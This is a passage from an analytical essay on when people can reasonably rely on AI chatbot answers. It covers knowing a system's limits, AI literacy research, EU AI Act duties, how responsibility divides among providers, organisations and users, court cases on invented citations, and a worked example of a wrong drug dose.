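The first four rows restate what earlier sections found, and they overlap with Lange's conditions for withholding deference. The last two need more explanation.

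A company that puts a chatbot on its website usually gives the model instructions that customers don't see. Suppose a bank instructs its assistant to discuss only the bank's own products. A customer asks for the best savings account, and the assistant describes the best one the bank offers. Everything it tells her may be true, but she doesn't learn that another bank pays twice as much interest. She couldn't detect this omission from a published error rate, because graders who count false statements wouldn't count it.

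Providers may also have a commercial reason to be vague about their systems' limits. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) conclude in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that companies may benefit from targeting customers who know less about AI, and that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. The American Marketing Association's summary of their work for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), includes a discussion question about where to draw the line between creating excitement and misleading people. Users can't assume that every provider will draw that line where they would.

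A solicitor who gives careless advice risks her licence, which gives her clients some reason to expect care. A chatbot's users don't have this reason because it has no stake in the outcome, though that doesn't make its answers less likely to be true. A solicitor also usually finds out how much is at stake for a client. Someone who is curious about a mushroom and someone who is about to cook it may type the same words into a chatbot, so the second person has to allow for the risk herself.

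### Two people with the same wrong answer

In October 2026, a landlord in Leeds tells a tenant to leave within two months without giving a reason. She asks a chatbot whether he can do this, and it says he can, under section 21 of the Housing Act 1988, if he gives two months' notice in the proper form. That was correct for many years, until the Renters' Rights Act ended such evictions in England on 1 May 2026. The chatbot did not search the web, and its training text is older than the change.

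The tenant shows the answer to two friends. One of them volunteered at a housing charity until 2023. The answer matches what he learned there about section 21 and the two months' notice, so he advises the tenant to start looking for a flat. The other friend has never read any housing law, but she knows that a chatbot that hasn't searched the web may have missed a recent change, and that losing a home is serious enough to justify a check. She opens the government's page on evictions and finds that a landlord now needs a legal reason to evict a tenant.

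The former volunteer knew much more about housing, but his knowledge had the same gap as the system's, so his agreement added nothing.

The result would have been the opposite if the chatbot had said that the landlord could demand a deposit of eight weeks' rent. The limit for most tenancies has been five weeks since 2019, so the former volunteer would have noticed the mistake at once. His friend would have had no particular reason to doubt the answer, because the rule isn't new, the question is common and the tenant left nothing out. She would have caught the mistake only if she thought the sum was large enough to check anyway.

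Knowing a system's limits protects a user from whole kinds of mistake across every subject, beyond the mistakes she can catch because she knows the facts. As systems improve on common and settled questions, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will probably be about recent changes, rare details and unusual cases. That would strengthen the argument for learning the limits, but knowing facts would still be useful.

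### When noticing a limit takes knowledge of the subject

The woman with her father's will could have told the chatbot that he lived in Edinburgh. But to see that this mattered, she would have had to suspect that Scots law differs from English law, which is already knowledge about wills. Similarly, a patient may not realise that her question is rare. This is a serious objection, because it suggests that nobody can learn a system's limits without learning a good deal about the subject.

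Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, describes Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and believes that white people are superior, although no scientific evidence supports this. If the AI that selects her social media feed shows her only people who agree with her, she has no way to notice whose views are missing. An AI system may also give her an accurate statistic that links skin colour to success in her society. She will probably take it as support for her belief unless she already understands that a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

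A little knowledge can also do harm. *Knowing About Knowing (2023)* argues that an illusion of competence can make it harder for people to rely on AI appropriately. The former volunteer had this problem because he trusted his memory of the law too much.

The objection can be partly answered, because a user doesn't need to know about housing or medicine to ask how recent the information is, who provides the assistant or how much she stands to lose. To find missing context, she can ask the chatbot which facts about her situation would change its answer. A model with information about Scots law may well mention where the father lived, even though it gave its first answer without asking. She still couldn't be sure that it had listed every relevant fact.

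Other people can also work out some of what a user needs to know about a system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* raises the question of what 85% accuracy on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, means to an everyday user, and suggests simple summaries of how well a system is likely to perform. A summary such as "often wrong about deadlines that differ between states" would help a voter who could not have discovered this pattern herself.

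The objection is still partly right. A user also needs some basic knowledge of the subject, such as that the law of wills varies between countries or that some medicines are dangerous together. This is a tiny fraction of what a solicitor or a pharmacist learns, but without it the user won't know which details to mention. Anyone who argues that users should learn a system's limits should therefore recommend learning these basics too.

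### Understanding as well as correct answers

A chatbot may correctly tell a driver that her car stalls in the rain because of a cracked ignition lead. She then has a true belief from a good source. She understands the problem if she also grasps how the stalling depends on the lead well enough to predict that the car will have trouble on damp mornings too, and that a new carburetor wouldn't help.

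The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding of this kind as a set of abilities, such as explaining something in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A source can supply the explanation, but readers don't acquire these abilities just by believing it. Many people also value understanding for its own sake. A person who learned only where a system fails, and accepted its answers everywhere else, might have many true beliefs but understand very little.

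Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that more reliable systems worsen users' lack of understanding, because the more often an answer is right, the less reason people have to work out why. If enough people stop asking why, fewer can do the parts of their jobs, or of their duties as citizens, that require understanding.

Tech.co's *Yet Another Study Shows That AI Use Makes You Less Knowledgeable* describes a study that is consistent with this. People learned about a topic from either an AI system or Google, then wrote advice on it for a friend. The AI group learned less and wrote less detailed, less helpful advice. Someone who only wants a quick answer may not mind learning less, but it could make her advice to others worse.

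Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that people may not notice the understanding they have lost. *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024) describes how scientists hope to use AI to summarise the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data too complex for people and judge other scientists' work. Messeri and Crockett fear that a scientist who gets accurate predictions from a model will believe she understands what it predicts. She may also think she is exploring every hypothesis when she is exploring only those that suit her AI tools, and she may think the tools are objective when they reflect the views of the people who built them and produced their data.

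Messeri and Crockett base this prediction on research in psychology and the social sciences, much of it older than chatbots, and not on measurements of AI's effects. The psychology is well established, though. In one line of experiments, people rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips quite highly until a researcher asks them to explain how one works. Users can test their understanding of a chatbot's explanation in a similar way, by closing the window and trying to write it out.

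The objection stands, and it shows that people should sometimes work through the reasons themselves, perhaps with the system as a tutor. It doesn't show that they should learn more of the system's facts, since memorising a fact brings them no closer to understanding it than reading it on a screen. Nobody has time to work through the reasons for every question, and Hila seems to accept this. On Hila's view, people who lack their own grounds for a belief must consistently evaluate how reliable their sources are, and their duty to meet these standards holds within their domains of competence. A cardiologist ought to understand why a drug works, but her patient can reasonably settle for good evidence that it does. To judge that evidence, he needs to know the limits of whoever gave it to him.

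Hila's assumption that language models pass on information people have already justified now looks dated, because the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 included proofs that no person had found. Nobody yet understands results like these, so somebody will have to develop that understanding from the beginning.

### Do people who know more about AI use it better?

People can know about a limit and still do nothing about it. In F-Secure's survey, many people said that checking was their own responsibility but seldom did it. *Super-intelligence or Superstition? (2024)* gives another reason to doubt that understanding a system is enough. Its participants received entirely fictitious AI predictions about their own behaviour and rated them as valid, reliable, useful and personal. Their belief seemed to depend more on paranormal beliefs and positive attitudes to AI than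 on their familiarity with the technology.

Knowing a specific limit of a system helps users more than a general warning does. A user who knows that an assistant has not searched the web, for example, has reason to doubt its answers about recent events in particular. Experiments could test whether people act on such knowledge, but most research has studied AI literacy, which is much broader.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks (2026)* cites Long and Magerko's widely used account of AI literacy, which lists 17 competencies. Only one is the ability to identify AI's strengths and weaknesses. A person could therefore be quite literate by this account and still be poor at predicting where a chatbot will fail.

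Many researchers measure AI literacy by asking people to rate themselves. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons (2026)*, 121 participants rated themselves an average of 5.17 on a scale from 1 to 7. One item asked how often they used products such as ChatGPT, so frequent use would raise a person's score even if they never checked the answers.

#### Willingness to use AI

Tully and colleagues used a better method, giving people tests with right and wrong answers, and found that those who knew less about AI tended to want to use it more. About 64% of the 301 people they had first surveyed online expected the opposite. In one study, 234 American students took a 25-question test and then rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them, from "not at all" (1) to "hand in what it writes" (5). Each additional right answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with 21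 right answers would on average be 0.4 points below one with 13. This is a small difference, and test scores account for only about 5% of the variation in students' ratings.

The proposed explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. Someone may think that a program needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes people will find funny. A person who knows that it can do this by matching patterns is less impressed. In another study, people who scored higher on knowledge of AI rated it as more capable and feared it less, so they were not simply hostile to it.

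The seventh study is the most relevant to relying on AI well. Tully and colleagues had 1,006 people choose between AI and a human for various tasks. People who knew less about AI were more inclined to choose it for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, while people who knew more were more inclined to choose it for other tasks. Those who knew more therefore varied their choice more with the kind of task, as good reliance requires.

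Tully and colleagues sorted tasks by whether they seem to need human qualities, not by how well AI performs them. Persuading a stranger to give money to charity seems to need human qualities, yet in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment an AI system raised far more than professional canvassers did. Tully and colleagues measured people's willingness to use AI, so their studies can't show whether people who know more about AI are better at judging when to use it.

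#### Overconfidence

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues measured how well people judge their own performance when they use AI. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, the participants solved 13.0 problems but believed they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone solved 13.7, and people in an earlier study who had no AI solved 9.5.

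People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their test results more. Fernandes and colleagues describe this as a link between higher AI literacy and less accurate self-assessment, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Participants also rated their own critical appraisal of AI and practical skill with it, and neither rating was reliably related to overestimation. Someone who rates her technical knowledge generously may also rate her test results generously, and this alone could produce a small correlation.

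The participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Their self-rated AI literacy made no detectable difference to how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment. People who used ChatGPT still overestimated their scores by 3.8 points. A group that didn't use it overestimated theirs by 3.9, so people can make this mistake without using AI.

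The participants' beliefs about ChatGPT may explain much of their error in the first experiment. Afterwards, they guessed that it would have solved nearly 18 of the 20 problems by itself, about four more than it did. Well over half described relying on it heavily, copying in the questions and accepting its answers. Someone who copies from a source that she thinks got 18 right will expect a similar score. She could have avoided this mistake by knowing that ChatGPT solves about 14 of these 20 problems, even if she didn't know how a language model works.

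#### Training

*Train Yourself as an LLM (2026)* tested a form of training in which people play the part of a language model as it learns. Participants scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy questionnaire (55.2 against 51.4) and slightly higher on understanding AI's advantages and disadvantages (5.78 against 5.48). But they didn't rate themselves as significantly better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them (5.53 against 5.42), although persuasion was a main concern of the project. Even a higher rating would have been weak evidence that they could resist persuasion.

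The objection that knowledge may not change conduct therefore holds for general AI literacy. People who know more about AI seem somewhat more selective about what they use it for, but there is little sign that they judge its answers better. The evidence against teaching specific limits is weaker, because neither Tully and colleagues nor Fernandes and colleagues tested what people do when given a system's record on the task in front of them. Someone should run that experiment. For now, the gains from money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment make practice look more promising than lessons.

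### The duty to train staff under EU law

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required some organisations to teach people about the AI they use. The EU weakened this duty in 2026 through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU published the amending regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

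Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording of the AI literacy duty. Organisations previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the new text adds that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means. A doctor similarly has a duty to treat a patient with care but not to cure him. The duty is still legally binding, so an organisation that does nothing breaks the law.

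The duty covers providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them in their work. It also covers contractors and others who use the systems on an organisation's behalf. The measures must take account of what people already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

Article 4's training requirement doesn't cover private users, because the Act does not count someone as a deployer if they use AI for a personal, non-professional activity. If a bank clerk uses a chatbot to help answer customers, the bank has to support her training. A woman at home who asks a chatbot about her father's will gets no such help, though she may have more to lose. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI systems, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to train them.

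Organisations have a lot of freedom in what they teach. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, explains in *AI literacy* that the law requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer, although the regulator recommends keeping records of any training. It suggests starting with basic terms, the history of AI and an overview of the technology, then covering the systems the organisation uses and their risks, and finally each person's role. If the argument for limits is right, most staff should spend little time on the history. The bank clerk mainly needs to know when the assistant's information on interest rates was last updated, which questions it tends to get wrong and when to ask a colleague.

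Dropping the requirement of a "sufficient level" of AI literacy is defensible, since researchers still have no good way to measure it and an organisation can hardly guarantee a level without one. But a course may now satisfy Article 4 without making anyone better at spotting mistakes. To check whether a course has worked, an employer can give staff twenty answers from the system they use, some of them wrong, and count how many wrong answers they catch and how many right ones they reject.

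## Who is responsible when an answer someone relied on is wrong

Even a well-trained bank clerk will sometimes pass on a wrong answer from her AI assistant. If a customer loses money because of it, he will want to know who is responsible. Someone who gets bad advice from a human adviser can usually start by blaming the adviser, but a language model can't accept blame or repair the harm.

### Koskinen's argument about science

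Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this is a serious problem for science. Hardwig's physicists accepted work from colleagues that they couldn't have checked. Most philosophers who study such teams hold what Koskinen calls the necessary trust view, that this is reasonable only if the members can trust one another and not merely find one another reliable. A colleague who invents data has betrayed the others, and they can hold him to account.

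Ordinary instruments fit this view. A biologist may not know how her microscope works, but its designers do, and she can trust them to have built it properly. An opaque AI system is different because even its developers can't fully follow how it reaches its results. Koskinen describes a round, brightly coloured sticker that researchers designed to confuse programs that label photographs. Wherever they put it, the programs labelled the picture a toaster, and the researchers could only partly explain why. A scientist would probably notice if a program labelled a seagull a toaster, but she could easily miss a subtler mistake.

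Koskinen also worries about decisions that depend on values. Someone who sorts medical images has to decide how much evidence is enough to call a patient ill, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The sorter's colleagues have to trust them to make that decision acceptably. If a program developed its own way of sorting images during training, there may be nobody who made the decision and can defend it.

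Koskinen concludes that scientists now depend on systems for which nobody can take "full, informed responsibility", and that existing accounts of trust in science don't cover this. The argument applies only when scientists use the output to justify a claim. A chemist who gets an idea from an opaque system and then tests that idea in the laboratory can use the test results to justify it.

#### Trusting the people behind the system

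Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that taking responsibility for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument needs the first meaning, which Peters thinks is too demanding. Parents don't fully understand their three-year-old's behavior, but other people still hold them responsible for the damage he causes. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so under the first meaning they couldn't take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

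Peters says that parents are commonly liable by law for such damage. In England, however, they are generally liable only if they failed to supervise the child properly. The English rule helps his argument, because it makes parents answer for something they can control.

Koskinen had already considered the comparison with human minds. Scientists justify a claim by publishing evidence that others can examine, not by describing what went on in their heads, and an opaque system may offer no equivalent evidence. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers that explanation tools such as LIME can help. A neuroradiologist might support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on a scan. A tool can similarly highlight the parts of the scan that most influenced a program, and developers can test the explanation by covering those parts and checking whether the program does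 worse.

The comparison is inexact because plaques are evidence of the disease, whereas a highlighted area shows only what affected the program. A doctor who sees plaques in the area can judge whether the diagnosis is reasonable, but if she recognises nothing there, she has learned little about whether the patient is ill.

*Of opaque oracles* gives what seems to be the best reply, using the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can rely on it if tests have convincingly shown that it is reliable for the task, and if they can trust the researchers who ran the tests. Those researchers can answer for their tests without understanding everything the program learned. People outside science can also look for someone who can answer for such tests, but nobody has done the tests for many of the questions they ask chatbots.

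Peters also objects that Koskinen's view would let developers avoid responsibility by pointing out that their systems are opaque. In a response that Peters quotes, Koskinen denies this, saying that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building a tool even if they can't take informed responsibility for how it reaches its results.

### The fact, the choice to rely and the design

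Koskinen's response shows that people can be responsible for different things. Suppose the bank's assistant says that a customer can withdraw her savings early without a penalty. The clerk passes this on, and the customer loses £400.

Someone responsible for a fact vouches for it and has to produce the evidence or correct the mistake. The bank can do this because it wrote the terms of the account, but the assistant can't. The clerk is responsible for relying on the answer without opening those terms. The assistant's provider is responsible for designing a system that states penalties without looking them up, and the bank's managers are responsible for giving it to clerks.

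One of these people may have acted badly while another acted well. If the assistant had been right about penalties for years and the clerk had no reason to doubt it, relying on it may have been sensible even though the design was poor. Liability is separate from blame, so the bank may owe the customer £400 even if nobody was at fault.

### Babushkina on deciding responsibly

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina asks what a responsible person should do before anything goes wrong, whereas discussions of AI and responsibility are usually about whom to blame afterwards. She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal they can't see. Their only information comes from a program that is advertised as having a high success rate. It classifies the animal from a photograph as probably a dog. But every wolf in the program's training photographs was standing in snow, so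 it identifies wolves by the snow and may well classify a wolf photographed on grass as a dog.

A parent could bring the animal home ready to accept the blame if it bit her children, yet do nothing to prevent a bite. Babushkina calls this readiness responsibility *for* decision-making. Responsibility *in* decision-making is her term for the care the parent should take while deciding. This care includes a duty to evaluate the program's output as a reason, which means asking what makes it a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog. If the parent can't find an answer, she doesn't have enough information and should look for other confirmation or accept that she is taking a risk.

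An ordinary user can carry out this duty even though she can't inspect the program. She can ask what kinds of photos people have tested it on, or ask someone at the shelter to look at the animal.

However, Babushkina goes too far in saying that when a belief based on such output is correct, it is largely by luck. It wouldn't be luck if the program had a good record on animals photographed against many backgrounds. Babushkina objects that nothing guarantees the next answer will be correct, but a vet can't guarantee that either.

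### Matthias on responsibility gaps

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for what some machines do. If someone burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias attributes the difference to control. The user knows what the product will do from its instructions or, with candles, from common knowledge, so he can decide how to use it. If it does something else, he had less control over what happened.

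Machines that learn while in use don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the movements of people in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer couldn't have predicted this. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

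A company can be responsible for its chatbot's wrong answers even if nobody could have predicted each one. If the chatbot answers a million questions about medicines and is wrong 0.1% of the time, the company can expect about a thousand wrong answers. It can decide whether to offer the chatbot for this purpose, what to warn people about and which questions the chatbot should decline. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

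Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells under a microscope. Its designers chose to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer, even though this meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if the program's limits were clearly known in advance. That seems right, because the programmer can explain why a missed cancer would be worse. The programmer can defend that choice without knowing exactly how the program recognises a cancer cell, which also answers part of Koskinen's worry about values.

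Matthias says the program is meant to help in places that have no human expert to confirm each diagnosis. Many people likewise ask a chatbot because they can't afford a solicitor or get an appointment with a doctor, so telling them to have a professional verify every answer doesn't help them.

### Elish on blame without control

A person can also get the blame for something she had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who built and managed it.

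One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made mistakes. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of the cooling water, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters, one of which clogged on the morning of the accident.

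Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. She deserved some blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely requires them to step in.

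An employer can make it easy to blame an employee for mistakes she had no time to find. Suppose a company tells her to check and initial 200 AI-written letters in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 letters and has to initial and send the other 152 unchecked.

### Is it fair to hold the user responsible?

If people are responsible only for what they can control, there is good reason not to hold a user responsible for an error she had no way to detect. She is still responsible for choosing to rely on the answer, given what was at stake and what checks she had made, because she could control that choice.

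Suppose a man asks a chatbot which of two seedlings is a weed, and pulls up the wrong one. Later he asks whether a wild berry is safe, and gives it to a neighbour's child, who falls ill. He couldn't have judged either answer, but a mistake about the berry is much more serious, and he didn't have to give it to her. He would have been just as careless if the berry had turned out to be harmless, though probably nobody would have complained.

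Someone can rely responsibly on an answer that turns out to be wrong. If a child has an allergic reaction on a boat with no doctor and no working radio, her mother may have nothing better than a language model stored on her laptop. If the mother describes the symptoms carefully and follows reasonable advice that fails, she isn't to blame.

The user is at fault only if she could realistically have taken a better option, such as checking the answer, using a different source or not acting at all, and had reason to think she needed to. Without this limit, any user could be blamed for not checking, which would make her a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system's failure that she had little control over.

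The American judge Learned Hand gave a similar rule for negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. A person is careless if she fails to take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. This resembles the earlier calculation of what a check is worth, except that here the loss may fall on somebody who never agreed to the risk.

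### Invented cases in court

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI system has invented a court case, and that citing it would cost the client £5,000. Looking the case up is then worth up to £100 (0.02 × £5,000), and it takes a lawyer a couple of minutes. This is why judges have had little sympathy for lawyers who don't check.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline because a metal serving cart hit his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research and put several cases it had invented into a brief. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the court asked for copies, and Mata's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written.

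Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He punished them for failing to check the cases and for continuing to defend the cases after they had reason for doubt.

Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments have support, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Signing makes her answerable to the court for how carefully she prepared the brief, but it doesn't guarantee that everything in it is true. LoDuca had relied on Schwartz rather than ChatGPT, but that didn't excuse him, because he had made no inquiry of his own.

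The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI systems had invented, which listed more than 700 by the end of 2025. Courts have found more such material since. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer. The number is a minimum because it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and it doesn't show how often lawyers who use AI submit invented material.

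The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) says that lawyers must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of the AI tools they use, though they need not become experts in AI. How much they have to verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program on similar documents may need to check its summaries less closely than one who hasn't. Managers must set clear policies and make sure that staff follow them.

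In June 2025, England's High Court considered two cases with false citations. In one, a client had done legal research with the help of AI, and his solicitor had used it without checking. Eighteen of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The judges said the solicitor should not have depended on his client for legal research. They also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes.

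### Doctors who follow or reject advice

A lawyer can look up a citation, but a doctor often has to act before she can find out whether an AI system's advice is right. American law generally makes her liable if she harms a patient by departing from the standard of care, meaning what competent doctors would do.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen consider an AI system that recommends several times the usual dose of a cancer drug. If the doctor follows the advice and it is wrong, she is probably liable. If the advice is right but she gives the usual dose and the patient dies, she probably isn't liable, because other doctors would have done the same. The law therefore gives her a reason to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, and to ignore it when it differs, which is when it might help most. This could change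 if consulting AI becomes part of the standard of care.

A jury's judgment of a doctor may depend on what an AI recommended and whether she followed it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged her less harshly if she followed that advice than if she rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way.

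Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment about radiologists. People were more inclined to find a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it, but less so if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms. That seems reasonable, since ignoring a warning from a system that is nearly always right is much worse than ignoring one from a system that is wrong half the time.

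### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and deciding who gets credit. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

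Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This goes further than the general duty to support AI literacy, and it fits Elish's criticism, because an organisation can't comply just by naming someone to take the blame. An employee with 2.4 minutes for each letter has hardly any support. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each decision, so regulators and courts will have to judge how much is enough.

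The Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. Most everyday questions to a chatbot will remain outside Article 14 even then, because they aren't high-risk uses.

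### Disclaimers and the liability of companies

Providers try to limit their liability through their terms of use. Under OpenAI's terms, users should not treat its output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Its 2024 terms for customers outside Europe limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Such limits aren't always enforceable. In Britain, for example, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence.

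A disclaimer can still affect the outcome of a case. In 2023, a journalist using ChatGPT got the false answer that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled against him in 2025. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and to the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the story.

Companies that put chatbots on their own websites can less easily blame the user. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but another page on the site contradicted this. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have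 known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. He had no special reason to check the chatbot's answer, and the airline could easily have made it match its policy.

A general warning that a system can make mistakes should do less to excuse the provider when the provider knows where the mistakes occur. A company that has found its chatbot is often wrong about drug interactions could warn users about that subject or have the chatbot decline such questions.

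It is less clear whether a wrong answer can make a provider liable for a defective product. A new EU directive, due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but its preamble says that information is not one. In a 2021 case under the old rules, a reader had a painful reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the newspaper's advice or the output of a faulty machine.

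### A wrong dose

Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI assistant that reads patients' notes and suggests doses. A junior doctor asks it how much gentamicin, an antibiotic, to give an elderly man with failing kidneys. His body will clear the drug slowly, so the ordinary dose could damage his hearing. The assistant suggests the ordinary dose, the doctor prescribes it, and the patient loses part of his hearing.

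Before selling the assistant, the provider had tested it on 10,000 past cases:

| Patients | Cases | Wrong doses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 9,500 | 95 | 1% |
| Poor kidney function | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 170 | 1.7% |

The provider, the hospital and the doctor have different duties, and each would need different evidence to show that they had met them:

| | Duties | What they would have to show |
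|---|---|---|
| Provider | Test the assistant on the kinds of patient it will be used for, report where it does badly, and fix or restrict it there | The results for patients with poor kidney function, when it gave them to the hospital, and why it considered the assistant safe enough to sell |
| Hospital | Test the assistant locally, tell doctors its limits, and give them the time and authority to reject its advice | Its own test results, what it told staff, their workload, and what it did about earlier mistakes |
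| Doctor | Make the checks that the drug and the patient call for | What she asked, whether she looked at the kidney results, and why she accepted the dose |

If the provider told the hospital only about the overall error rate of 1.7%, it is seriously at fault, because it hid the figure that mattered most for this patient. But the hospital could have found the problem itself. Testing the assistant on just 20 patients with poor kidney function would have had about a 96% chance of revealing at least one mistake (1 − 0.85^20). The hospital would have to explain why it didn't do this before letting doctors use the assistant.

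The provider's silence doesn't excuse the doctor either. Doctors learn in training that gentamicin is dangerous for people with failing kidneys, so she didn't need the error rates to know this. If the man's blood results were on her screen and she had a minute, she should have read them. By signing the prescription, she also vouched for the dose, which the assistant couldn't do. Her share of the blame would be much smaller if the hospital's software hid the results, or if she had too many patients to look at them.

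The doctor, the hospital and the AI provider could all be seriously at fault, because the doctor's carelessness doesn't make the provider's silence any less wrong. A court does have to divide the compensation, though, and it may make the hospital, as the doctor's employer, pay first.

Suppose that all three did their jobs. The provider reported the error rate and the hospital passed it on. The doctor checked that morning's blood results, which were normal, and agreed with the suggested dose. But the man's kidneys failed suddenly that afternoon. Nobody is to blame, but he has still lost part of his hearing. Matthias notes that societies often share the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. New Zealand does this for many injuries from medical treatment, so a patient there can get help without proving that anyone was at fault.

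## Keeping the skill needed to notice errors

The junior doctor could have caught the wrong dose of gentamicin because she had learned that the drug is dangerous for people with failing kidneys. If she lets an assistant choose every dose for the next ten years, she may no longer catch a mistake like that. Researchers call this deskilling, which means losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine.

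Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem among people who supervise industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Once a machine does the routine work, operators have to step in only when something unusual happens, so they need more skill than before but get less practice.

### Why the loss is hard to see

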